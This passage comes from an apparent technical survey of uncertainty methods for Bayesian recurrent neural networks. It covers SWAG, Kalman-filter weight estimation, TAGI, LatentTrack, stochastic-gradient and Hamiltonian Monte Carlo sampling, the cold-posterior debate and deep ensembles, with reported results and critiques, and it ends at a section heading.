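SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) needs no curvature at all. After ordinary training has nearly converged, gradient descent continues with a fairly high, constant learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the low-loss region. The method records them at intervals, typically once per pass through the data. From these snapshots it computes the mean $\bar w$, the variance of each weight, and a matrix $D$ whose columns are the last $K$ deviations from the running mean. A weight draw is

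$$w = \bar w + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\, s \circ z_1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, D\, z_2,$$

where $s$ contains the standard deviations and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussian noise. The last term supplies correlations. With $K = 20$, SWAG stores about 22 numbers per weight.

Reusing weights across time steps causes no difficulty for SWAG, since it needs only ordinary gradients. Its weak point is that the spread of the snapshots depends partly on the learning rate, not just on the posterior. Near the bottom of a quadratic loss, doubling a small learning rate roughly doubles the variance of the weights that training visits, although the posterior hasn't changed. This dependence may help explain SWAG's wide intervals in the Beijing air-quality test. The snapshots also usually stay around one peak of the posterior.

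### Weights as a hidden state

Filtering treats the weights as an unknown state that may drift:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + q_t, \qquad y_t = f(x_{1:t}, w_t) + r_t, \qquad q_t \sim N(0, Q), \quad r_t \sim N(0, R).$$

The extended Kalman filter keeps a mean $\hat w$ and a covariance $P$. Before each observation, it predicts:

$$\hat w_{t|t-1} = \hat w_{t-1}, \qquad P_{t|t-1} = P_{t-1} + Q.$$

Then it computes the derivatives $J_t$ of the output with respect to the weights and updates:

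$$K_t = P_{t|t-1} J_t^\top \big(J_t P_{t|t-1} J_t^\top + R\big)^{-1},$$
$$\hat w_t = \hat w_{t|t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - \hat y_t), \qquad P_t = (I - K_t J_t)\, P_{t|t-1}.$$

The gain $K_t$ determines how far a forecast error moves each weight, and weights with greater uncertainty move further. In the one-weight series, if the weight has a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.01 and no drift, and the latest value is 3, the forecast is 1.5. The gain is 0.0275, so a next value of 2.5 moves the mean to 0.5275. The precision rises from 100 to 109, which matches Bayes' rule exactly.

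For a network with hidden units, the filter uses the same tangent approximation as linearised prediction, and errors carry over from each update to the next. In a recurrent network, the current hidden state also depends on earlier weight estimates, so the derivative must include that dependence, either by carrying derivatives forward in time or by truncated backpropagation. Todorović, Stanković and Moraga, in *Derivative Free Training of Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead estimate the neurons' outputs and the weights jointly, with filters that need no derivatives.

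The covariance $P$ again limits the size of the network. At 20,000 weights, $P$ has 400 million entries, and the filter must update it after every observation. Diagonal filters avoid storing and updating the full matrix but lose the correlations between weights.

### How fast the weights drift

The choice of $Q$ largely determines the long-run uncertainty. Suppose every past value in the one-weight series has size 1. Without drift, the standard deviation of the weight falls to 0.01 after 10,000 observations. If the filter assumes a drift with standard deviation 0.01 per step, the weight's standard deviation levels off at 0.10, as if the series had about a hundred observations. With an assumed drift of 0.1 per step, it levels off at 0.31.

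Assuming no drift is risky when the true weight can change. If it jumps from 0.5 to −0.5 after 10,000 observations, the driftless filter takes another 10,000 to bring its estimate down to zero, while the filter with a drift of 0.01 takes about 70. Neither setting is right for a series that is stable for years and then breaks, because a constant $Q$ implies that change arrives at a steady rate.

A multi-step forecast should still draw the weights once from the current Gaussian and then add only the assumed drift.

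The uncertainty in a weight also depends on the noise variance. If the noise in the one-weight series had variance 4 instead of 1, the weight's standard deviation after ninety-nine past values of size 1 would be 0.20 instead of 0.10. De Freitas, Niranjan and Gee (2000) therefore estimate the noise processes online while estimating the weights with an extended Kalman filter.

Mirikitani and Nikolaev (2010), in *Recursive Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Time-Series Modeling*, adapt the noise level and the priors on the weights during training. Their method is a recursive form of Levenberg–Marquardt optimisation, which stabilises a curvature-based step by adding a damping term to the curvature. In the Bayesian version, the prior acts as the damping. When all the data are available at once, such a step is

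$$\Delta w = (\beta J^\top J + A)^{-1}(\beta J^\top e - A w),$$

where $e$ is the vector of errors, $\beta$ is the noise precision and $A$ is a diagonal matrix of prior precisions. In the one-weight series, a single step from zero lands on the posterior mean of 0.5, and the matrix that it inverts is the posterior precision of 100. The recursive method updates the weights and this matrix sequentially instead.

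Mirikitani and Nikolaev report that their method models artificial and real time series better than extended Kalman training or standard real-time recurrent learning. That supports their regularisation, but prediction accuracy doesn't test whether the covariance is right. The covariance matrix also remains a problem for large networks. Mirikitani (2010), in *Sequential recurrent connectionist algorithms for time series modeling of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposes an ensemble filter that needs less computation. The amount grows with $H^2$, where $H$ is presumably the number of hidden neurons. If so, in a fully connected network it grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

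### Gaussian inference through an LSTM

James Goulet's group at Polytechnique Montréal developed a method that updates every weight by formula, without gradient descent. The group introduced it for feedforward networks in *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), usually shortened to TAGI. Vuong (2024) extended it to LSTMs in *Analytically Tractable Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks with Structural Health Monitoring Applications*.

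TAGI gives every weight, gate, cell and hidden unit a mean and a variance. For two independent Gaussians, the product has

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mu_X \mu_Y, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(XY) = \sigma_X^2 \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_X^2 \mu_Y^2 + \sigma_Y^2 \mu_X^2.$$

These moments are exact, but TAGI treats the product as Gaussian when it isn't. It also replaces each sigmoid and tanh with its tangent at the mean. The forward pass then gives a Gaussian forecast. When the outcome arrives, TAGI updates the output by the Kalman formula, then works back layer by layer, correcting hidden states and weights in proportion to their covariance with the layer above. If an observation is missing, it skips the backward pass.

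TAGI makes all the covariance matrices diagonal to keep the computation linear in the number of weights. Vuong acknowledges that this understates predictive uncertainty. A small regression example shows the effect by comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler whose draws converge on the exact posterior. Recurrence makes the problem worse because the formulas treat the weights as independent of the hidden state that those weights produced. In the 20-step network, this gives a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.29, the same as if the weights changed at every step.

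TAGI also passes through the training data many times, using the posterior from one pass as the prior for the next. In the one-weight series, 50 such passes would count each observation 50 times and shrink the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.014. Vuong stops training at the pass with the best validation likelihood, which limits this shrinkage but makes the spread depend on the number of passes.

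Vuong's forecasting test used 370 hourly series of electricity consumption. Each series had its own LSTM with three layers of 40 units, which forecast a week in 24-hour blocks. The p50 loss is the total absolute error of the median forecasts divided by total consumption. The p90 loss scores the predicted 90% quantile, and penalises an outcome above it nine times as heavily as one equally far below. The results are averages over five runs, with the p50 loss first and the p90 loss second:

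| Method | Week from 31 March 2014 | Week from 1 September 2014 | Week from 25 December 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGI | 0.080 / 0.058 | 0.066 / 0.053 | 0.152 / 0.095 |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 0.080 / 0.056 | 0.064 / 0.052 | 0.160 / 0.100 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.086 / – | 0.077 / – | 0.159 / – |

TAGI and dropout perform about equally well. On road-traffic data, the ordinary LSTM had the lowest p50 loss in all three test weeks. TAGI's advantage is that it trains without gradient descent and predicts without repeated passes. The test reveals little about TAGI's weight distribution, because the forecasts also include observation noise with a fixed standard deviation, which Vuong chose by grid search.

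The LSTM failed on a series of crack measurements from a dam, where it couldn't follow a steady upward trend. *Coupling LSTM neural networks and state-space models through analytically tractable inference* (Vuong, Nguyen and Goulet, 2025) addresses such cases by combining the LSTM with a state-space model, which can track the level and trend while the LSTM learns the recurring pattern. Both parts use Gaussian updates, so one observation can correct both. In Vuong's thesis, the combination made better point forecasts of water leakage through a dam than a hand-built Bayesian linear model, with a mean squared error of 0.19 compared with 0.28. But its predicted probabilities were worse, with a log-likelihood over the 671 test days of −625.7 compared with −541.5.

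### Filtering a small latent state

If the full covariance is too large, one alternative is to filter something smaller. Haq (2026), in *LatentTrack*, tracks a latent state $z_t$ of eight numbers, and a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) turns it into all the weights $g(z_t)$ of a small predictor. A gated recurrent unit summarises the past. At each step, the method works as follows:

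1. Use the summary to predict a Gaussian for $z_t$.
2. Draw 100 values of $z_t$, generate a predictor from each and average their forecasts.
3. When the outcome arrives, update the summary by running the recurrent unit, with no further training.

Training maximises a separate bound for each step,

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y_t \mid x_t, g(z_t))] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid D_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid D_{1:t-1})\big),$$

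so the KL penalty recurs at every step, as it should for a state that changes. A "structured" version also conditions the prediction of $z_t$ on $z_{t-1}$.

Haq tested LatentTrack on temperature forecasts from the Jena Climate weather data. The rivals were the model of Chung and colleagues, a deep state-space model (another network with random states), MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop and an ensemble of ten. Each had about 20,000 parameters. These results come from one of 25 runs, which Haq selected as representative of the structured version:

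| Method | Mean NLL | Mean NLL without worst 1% of steps | Median NLL | Median squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentTrack, structured | 6.29 | 2.44 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| LatentTrack, unstructured | 12 billion | 2.73 | 2.62 | 4.68 |
| Deep state-space model | 2.97 | 2.87 | 2.95 | 15.38 |
| Chung and colleagues' model | 3.44 | 3.41 | 3.39 | 46.82 |
| MC dropout | 23.19 | 10.92 | 4.56 | 65.81 |
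| Bayes by Backprop | 19.20 | 17.57 | 8.24 | 69.83 |
| Deep ensemble | 29.85 | 28.27 | 10.62 | 76.92 |

LatentTrack performed best at a typical step, and its structured version ranked first on NLL at 58.8% of steps. But the deep state-space model was clearly the best on ordinary mean NLL. Haq attributes the difference to a single anomalous reading that disrupted every model's predictions, and prefers the trimmed figures. However, discarding each model's own worst steps removes the penalty for rare, confident mistakes, so the trimmed NLL is no longer a proper score. A model could give almost no probability to an event that happens once in 200 steps without worsening its trimmed score.

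The NLL exceeded a million at some step in 3 of 25 runs for the structured version and 1 of 25 for the unstructured one, which must be the run in the table. This happened less often for both versions than for the two rival models with random states.

The forecasting task may also have favoured LatentTrack. The target is the temperature six steps ahead, which Haq gives as 36 hours, but the method as described uses each target before making the next forecast. In live use, that temperature wouldn't be known until 36 hours after the forecast was made. The deep state-space model, which had the lowest errors after LatentTrack, also uses past targets directly.

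Haq assesses calibration with plots. In the representative run, LatentTrack's probability integral transform was closer to uniform than those of the other models, which suggests better calibration at ordinary steps. The calibration curves omit the most extreme 2% of the distribution, where the problems occurred.

At the anomalous reading, LatentTrack's draws differed sharply, while the rival models with random states mainly raised their noise estimates. Haq calls this spread epistemic and suggests using it to detect anomalies. It reflects uncertainty about which predictor suits current conditions, which new observations can reduce. But the hypernetwork and the recurrent unit have fixed weights, so, as with BARNN, the spread doesn't include uncertainty about those weights. If conditions change in a way that no value of $z_t$ can represent, the filter can't produce a suitable predictor.

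## Sampling weights and the quality of the exact posterior

The methods described so far choose a shape for the weight distribution in advance, such as a Gaussian or a set of masked networks, but sampling methods don't. They move the weights at random, so that the time spent in each region is proportional to its posterior probability, and save a copy of the weights at intervals. Each copy is a complete network, so using one copy for a whole sequence satisfies the shared-draw rule.

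### Langevin updates

Let $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$, which is the negative log posterior up to a constant. Gradient descent moves downhill on $U$ and stops at a minimum. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, adds Gaussian noise with variance $2\eta$ to every step:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla \tilde U(w_{t-1}) + \sqrt{2\eta}\; \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim N(0, I).$$

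Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\tilde U$ estimates $U$ from a minibatch of $M$ of the $N$ training examples:

$$\tilde U(w) = -\log p(w) - \frac{N}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(D_i \mid w).$$

With small steps, the noise spreads the weights out just as fast as the gradient pulls them together when their distribution matches the posterior. The one-weight series, where the posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.10, shows what happens with larger steps. The third column assumes minibatches of 11 of the 99 observations:

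| Step size | Standard deviation, full gradient | Standard deviation, minibatches | Steps per independent draw, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | about 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 199 |

Large steps make the spread too wide, and minibatches widen it further because their random errors add to the deliberate noise. The minibatch variance shrinks with $\eta^2$, while the variance of the deliberate noise shrinks only with $\eta$, so small steps fix the problem. However, they also make successive copies nearly identical. Duffield and colleagues note that the averages converge to the exact answer if the step size decreases suitably. In practice, many people keep the step size constant and accept some bias.

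A single step size rarely suits every weight in a recurrent network, because the gradients differ greatly in size. Preconditioned SGLD therefore tracks the squared gradients. With $g_t = \nabla \tilde U(w_{t-1})$,

$$v_t = \beta v_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t \circ g_t, \qquad G_t = \frac{1}{\lambda + \sqrt{v_t}},$$
$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, G_t \circ g_t + \sqrt{2\eta\, G_t} \circ \xi_t.$$

The small constant $\lambda$ prevents division by zero. A weight with gradients ten times as large gets a tenth of the step size and a tenth of the noise variance. Scaling both by the same factor leaves the target distribution unchanged if $G$ stays fixed. But $G$ changes with the weights, so the update needs a correction term, which takes a lot of computation and which most implementations omit. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) describes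 a sampler that avoids most of the resulting error by holding $G$ fixed for a whole pass through the data. The algorithm listing from Gan and colleagues has a plus sign in front of the gradient that should be a minus, since a plus would push the weights away from settings that fit the data.

Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) is a related method that adds momentum, so the weights keep moving in one direction for longer. SGLD and SGHMC are both stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC) methods.

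### Early results on text

Gan and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used SG-MCMC to train recurrent networks. Their results are now of historical interest. On the Penn Treebank, they trained two-layer LSTMs for 40 passes through the text, discarded the first 4 passes and then saved the weights every half pass, which gave them 72 networks to average. These are the test perplexities:

| Method | 200 units per layer | 650 units per layer | 1,500 units per layer |
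|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 113.5 | 123.1 | 127.7 |
| Gradient descent with dropout | 117.9 | 84.6 | 80.9 |
| SGLD | 108.6 | 121.2 | 131.4 |
| SGLD with dropout | 125.4 | 82.7 | 78.9 |

SGLD alone was the best method for the smallest network and the worst for the largest. In the two larger networks, adding SGLD to dropout lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats per word. Gan and colleagues suggest that SGLD injects too little noise to regularise a large network. However, sampling from the posterior requires a noise variance of $2\eta$, so if a network needs more noise, its prior is probably unsuitable or its weights haven't been sampled well.

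The perplexity of 78.9 is worse than the 73.4 that Gal and Ghahramani reached with shared dropout masks in a network of the same size. The implementation may explain part of the gap, since Gan and colleagues' dropout baselines were also about two points worse than the published ones. Storage is another drawback. If the word vectors also have 1,500 entries, the largest network has 66 million weights, and 72 copies take up 19 gigabytes.

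Averaging mattered much more here than it did for Bayes by Backprop, where the mean weights alone kept almost all the gain. In a separate test, the smallest LSTM had a perplexity of 120.5 when trained with an ordinary optimiser. Adding noise but using only the final weights gave 122.1, averaging networks saved during ordinary training gave 114.9, and combining noise with averaging gave 109.4. On a task of sorting questions by topic, averaging without noise lowered the error from 8.14% to 7.54%, and adding noise as well lowered it only to 7.48%. Choosing networks far apart in training also helped. Twenty spread evenly over the run did as well as the last sixty.

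In image captioning, preconditioned SGLD did better than dropout. On 31,000 photographs from Flickr, its perplexity was 15.6, compared with 17.3 for shared dropout masks and 17.8 for no regularisation. Its BLEU score was 20.6, compared with 19.7 and 18.4. Training took 5.6 hours, compared with 3.5 for a network with ordinary dropout, and testing took more than five times as long because of the averaging.

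Preconditioned SGLD combined with dropout had the lowest error on each of five sentence-classification tasks. Its error on film reviews was 19.3%, compared with 20.2% for shared masks, but results varied by about one percentage point between test splits. Gan and colleagues show two ambiguous questions on which the sampled networks disagreed, which is encouraging, but they didn't measure calibration on any task.

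### A small network sampled in full

A small enough recurrent network doesn't need minibatches. McDermott and Wikle (2017), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Network Models for Forecasting and Quantifying Uncertainty*, sampled all the weights of a network with 20 hidden units, using the whole training set at every update. Their model is

$$h_t = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\delta}{|\lambda_W|}\, W h_{t-1} + U \tilde x_t\Big), \qquad y_t = \mu + V_1 h_t + V_2 (h_t \circ h_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

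where $\tilde x_t$ contains the current input and several earlier ones. Dividing $W$ by its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_W$ and multiplying by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 keeps the hidden state from becoming unstable. The squared hidden units let the model produce more extreme forecasts. Each weight has a mixture prior with a narrow and a wide component, like that of Blundell and colleagues, and the priors on $W$ and $U$ also have hard upper and lower limits.

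The matrices $W$ and $U$ are difficult to sample because together they determine every hidden state, so a change in one alters which values of the other fit the data. McDermott and Wikle add a random transformation of $W$ between the two updates to loosen this dependence. They report that the samples soon became degenerate without it. They ran 100,000 iterations, discarded the first 25,000 and kept every fifth one after that, which left 15,000 draws of the weights.

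They compared their forecasts with those of three other models. One was an ensemble of echo-state networks, which are recurrent networks whose recurrent weights are random and never trained. The others predicted each value from a linear or a quadratic function of the previous values. Each cell gives the mean squared error and then the CRPS, which is comparable only within a column:

| Model | Simulated weather | Pacific temperatures | El Niño region of the Pacific |
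|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled recurrent network | 13.09 / 154.5 | 0.248 / 3.40 | 0.193 / 0.29 |
| Echo-state ensemble | 13.99 / 166.3 | 0.288 / 3.72 | 0.261 / 0.35 |
| Quadratic model | 14.85 / 172.5 | 0.309 / 3.92 | 0.619 / 0.54 |
| Linear model | 15.11 / 166.6 | 0.328 / 3.75 | 0.785 / 0.70 |

The simulated data came from Lorenz-96, a chaotic system of equations that imitates weather around a circle. The network received noisy data from 18 locations, but not the smaller-scale variables that influence them, and forecast three steps ahead. Its 95% intervals contained 95.1% of 1,350 test values, while the echo-state ensemble's contained 86.4%. This coverage is among the best reported for a Bayesian recurrent network, though the system and its noise stayed the same from training to test.

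The Pacific forecasts covered the extreme El Niño of 2015–16 with a lead time of six months. McDermott and Wikle first compressed the temperatures at 2,229 locations into ten principal components. The network underestimated the peak, as most models did, but its 95% intervals for the El Niño index contained every observed value. However, there were only twelve forecasts, and intervals with a true coverage of 90% would contain all twelve values 28% of the time if the values were independent.

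In a third test, the network forecast unemployment in twelve Midwestern states six months ahead, through the recession that began in 2008. Its squared error was 0.605, compared with 0.867 for the next-best model. All four models predicted the initial rise poorly.

These are good forecasts, but they don't show how much sampling helped. McDermott and Wikle didn't train the same network by ordinary optimisation or fit a variational distribution to it, so the architecture and priors may account for much of the advantage. They also found that using more than 20 hidden units gave similar accuracy but made the sampler much slower.

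### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on film reviews

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can handle far more weights, given enough computation. It is the method Neal used in the 1990s, and it treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding without friction over the surface $U$. Each draw works as follows:

1. Draw a random momentum $m \sim N(0, I)$.
2. Simulate the particle's motion in many small steps of size $\Delta$, each of which updates
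$$m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2} \nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, m, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2} \nabla U(w).$$
3. Compare the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|m\|^2$ before and after. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, \exp(H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}))$, and otherwise count the old weights again.

The third step corrects for errors in the simulation, so the draws converge on the exact posterior. If the simulation were perfect, it would conserve energy and HMC would accept every proposal. SGLD and SGHMC normally skip this step because computing $U$ exactly takes a full pass through the training data.

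The length of each simulated path determines how different the next draw is. In a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation $\alpha$, the particle swings back and forth with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its initial momentum, so the new draw is independent of the old one. Izmailov and colleagues therefore use a path of length $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. They tested this on a classifier of IMDB film reviews with a prior variance of 1/40 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, which gives

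$$\frac{\pi}{2} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{1/40}}{10^{-5}} = \frac{0.24836}{0.00001} \approx 24{,}836$$

gradient steps per draw.

The prior's width is a reasonable choice here because the data can't narrow the posterior much for most of the weights, as with Bayes by Backprop on the Penn Treebank. The network, a convolutional layer followed by an LSTM, has 2.7 million weights and only 25,000 positive-or-negative labels to learn from. Izmailov and colleagues found that the standard deviations of most weights were close to the prior's.

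They ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 400, giving 1,200 networks. This took about 30 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for ordinary training. On 512 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), one draw took 105 seconds, so each chain took about 13 hours. They present HMC as a reference for judging other methods and say it is impractical for most uses.

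No test can prove that a sampler has found the whole posterior, but disagreement between chains shows that it hasn't. The usual measure of disagreement is R-hat, which compares the variance of the pooled chains with the variance within each chain and is close to 1 when the chains agree. R-hat was below 1.1 for 98% of the predicted probabilities on film reviews, but it was very large for some of the weights, so the chains were visiting different parts of weight space.

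The two-peaked hidden-state example from the first section shows how both can be true. Chains at different peaks would give the weight a very large R-hat but still agree on the training input. They would disagree on a new input. Chains that agree on test reviews resembling the training reviews may therefore still disagree on unusual text.

The HMC average had higher accuracy and a better likelihood on IMDB than ordinary training, SGLD, a mean-field Gaussian and a deep ensemble. Its ECE was about the same as theirs. Izmailov and colleagues plot these results without giving the numbers, but they do report a shorter run of 80 draws with three different priors:

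| Prior | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic, with heavier tails | 86.9% | 0.304 | 0.024 |

The choice of prior hardly mattered here, whereas it made a great difference to Blundell and colleagues' digit classifiers. But the two mixture priors aren't comparable, because the narrow component here has a standard deviation of 0.08, at least thirty times theirs.

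For a ten-class image network, Izmailov and colleagues also measured how often each method's most likely class matched HMC's. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two:

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| SGHMC with cyclical step sizes | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
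| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

Apart from ordinary training, the mean-field Gaussian was furthest from the exact posterior. On images damaged by noise, blur and so on, HMC was no better than ordinary training, and every approximation was better than both. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that each HMC draw fits the training data less closely than an optimised network does, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on damaged ones. In a smaller test on handwritten digits with heavy noise, a single HMC draw was right about 20% of the time and an ordinary network about 60%. They didn't run a similar test on text, so it is unknown whether typing errors or unfamiliar vocabulary would have the same effect on the film-review network.

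### The dispute over temperature

If the exact posterior predicts badly, a better approximation to it isn't worth much. Wenzel and colleagues raised this concern by sampling from sharpened versions of the posterior,

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At temperature $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature narrows it, as if the data and the prior were each counted $1/T$ times. In the one-weight series, $T = 0.1$ reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.032. In the Langevin update, the temperature changes the noise variance from $2\eta$ to $2\eta T$, so $T = 0$ gives ordinary gradient descent.

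They used SG-MCMC with momentum on the same film-review network, with a standard Gaussian prior and an average of seven saved networks. The best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. At $T = 1$, the average did worse than a single network trained by gradient descent. That comparison somewhat favoured gradient descent, because they reported its best test result over all its passes through the data, but this doesn't affect the comparison between temperatures. Low temperatures also worked better for an image network. This became known as the cold posterior effect.

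Earlier researchers had often cooled their posteriors, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues list variational papers that multiply the KL penalty by factors between 1/2 and 0.00001, which has a similar effect. They also found that an implementation mistake in the paper that introduced preconditioned SGLD was equivalent to setting $T = 1/\sqrt{N}$. Gan and colleagues may also have cooled their posterior. They list a step size of 1 for the Penn Treebank, which in the formula above would add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to every weight at every step. An LSTM could not learn with that much noise, so their code presumably rescaled the loss or the noise.

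Izmailov and colleagues got the opposite result using HMC on film reviews. Of the temperatures they tried, from 0.03 to 10, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood, while the ECE was slightly better at lower temperatures. They ran only one chain of 40 draws at each temperature, so small differences mean little. $T = 1$ also beat ordinary training and a deep ensemble.

They then reran the code from Wenzel and colleagues with its default settings. At $T = 1$, the recurrent network reached 85.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.35 on film reviews, compared with the published 81% and 0.45. This casts doubt on the original result for that network, although they reproduced the effect on images.

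Duffield and colleagues retrained the network with several approximations, each at a range of temperatures and with five random seeds. Laplace and variational Gaussians did much better at lower temperatures. SGHMC improved only very slightly when cooled if it saved 27 networks from one run. Combining the final weights of 15 separate runs gave slightly better results, and cooling made them worse. Duffield and colleagues conclude that the benefit of cooling comes more from crude approximations than from Bayesian averaging. SGHMC was also a crude approximation, since its runs lasted only 30 or 60 passes through the data, but it didn't force the posterior into a Gaussian shape.

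### Explanations for cold posteriors

Inexact sampling is the explanation most relevant to the film-review network. SGLD's spread is too wide when its steps are large, and lowering the temperature compensates. In the one-weight series with a step size of 0.01 and full gradients, the variance is twice the correct value, and $T = 0.5$ corrects it exactly. Wenzel and colleagues argue against this explanation. Their sampler passed several diagnostic checks and agreed closely with HMC on small feedforward networks with artificial data. But those networks had ten units per layer, so that agreement is weak evidence about sampling 2.7 million weights.

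Inexact sampling can't be the only cause, however. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021), which reviews and tests the competing explanations, cites work by Adlam and colleagues on Gaussian process regression. The posterior there has an exact formula, yet cooling still helps if the model overestimates the noise in the data.

This is a form of underfitting, as the one-weight series shows. Suppose the model assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true value is 0.1. The posterior precision is then $1 + 99 = 100$, but it should be $1 + 990 = 991$. Setting $T = 0.1$ raises it to 1,000, which is almost right. The forecasts would still contain too much noise, because cooling changes only the distribution of the weights. Correcting the noise variance would fix both the posterior precision and the forecast noise.

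Curated labels can cause the same mismatch in classification. Aitchison (2020) considers a data set that keeps an example only if $S$ independent labellers agree on it. The likelihood of an agreed label is then proportional to $p(y \mid x, w)^S$, so an ordinary likelihood gives it too little weight. If each of three labellers would call a review positive with probability 0.9, the chance that an agreed label is positive is

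$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.1^3} = 0.999.$$

The theory predicts a best temperature of about $1/S$. Noci and colleagues produced a cold posterior effect by curating data artificially but found none in a real curated data set. Curation is therefore a possible cause of the effect, though perhaps not a common one.

Data augmentation has stronger evidence behind it, at least for images. It trains a network on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, which provide extra information that the likelihood doesn't count properly. Using the code from Wenzel and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues switched augmentation on and off in the image network:

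| | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ | NLL at $T = 1$ | NLL at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |

Cooling helped when the data were augmented and hurt when they were not. But as Noci and colleagues point out, augmentation can't explain the original result for the film-review network, which never used it.

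The remaining possible explanation is the prior. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for their image network from a standard Gaussian and found that a typical draw assigned almost every image to the same few classes. A prior has the most influence when data are scarce, and on small subsets of the film reviews the ordinary posterior deteriorated much faster than gradient descent did. Noci and colleagues also link the effect strongly to the prior, and describe work by Fortuin and colleagues in which heavier-tailed priors reduced it in fully connected networks.

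The prior may also explain some of the disagreement about film reviews, because cooling the posterior narrows the prior too. Raising a standard Gaussian to the power $1/T$ gives a Gaussian with variance $T$. At $T = 1/40$, which is in the range that worked best for Wenzel and colleagues, their prior becomes the one that Izmailov and colleagues used for their main experiment at $T = 1$. Some of the apparent benefit of a cold posterior could therefore come from the narrower prior. However, Izmailov and colleagues tried a range of prior variances on film reviews and beat ordinary training with all of them. Changing the variance also did not remove the benefit of cooling in Wenzel and colleagues' image network, which used augmentation.

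Noci and colleagues found that curation, augmentation or a bad prior can each produce the effect alone, so they don't expect a single fix. For the film-review LSTM, the evidence suggests that the cause is mainly inexact inference, perhaps combined with too wide a prior. That evidence comes from one architecture and one data set, and nobody in this dispute tested a recurrent forecaster.

Whether cooling improves the uncertainty depends on why it improves predictions. If the likelihood gives the data too little influence, cooling brings the spread of the weights closer to its correct value. If the problem is a crude Gaussian approximation, cooling can improve predictions while making the uncertainty worse. In the earlier example of two correlated weights, the mean-field fit gave their sum nearly twice its correct variance and their difference a twentieth of its correct variance. A temperature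 of 0.51 corrects the variance of the sum, which determines the predictions on familiar inputs. It also halves the variance of the difference, which was already too small, so the network becomes even more overconfident on inputs where the difference matters.

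## Uncertainty in text tasks and comparison with ensembles

Deep ensembles are the usual alternative to Bayesian networks. In the text experiments below, they were often the best of the LSTM methods, though flaws in some of the experiments make the size of their lead uncertain.

### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give this recipe:

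1. Start $M$ networks from different random weights, with $M = 5$ as the default.
2. Train each one on the whole training set, in its own random order, using a proper score such as the NLL as the loss.
3. Average the predicted probabilities, giving every network equal weight.

Older ensembles often trained each member on a random resample of the data. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on such resamples made their networks worse. Random initial weights and random ordering of the data made the members varied enough.

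For a numerical outcome, each network predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. With $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means, the variance of the combined forecast is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2,$$

which is the earlier split into noise and disagreement, with networks in place of weight draws. A recurrent ensemble also satisfies the shared-draw rule automatically, because each member keeps its own weights for the whole sequence.

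### Why different starts give different functions

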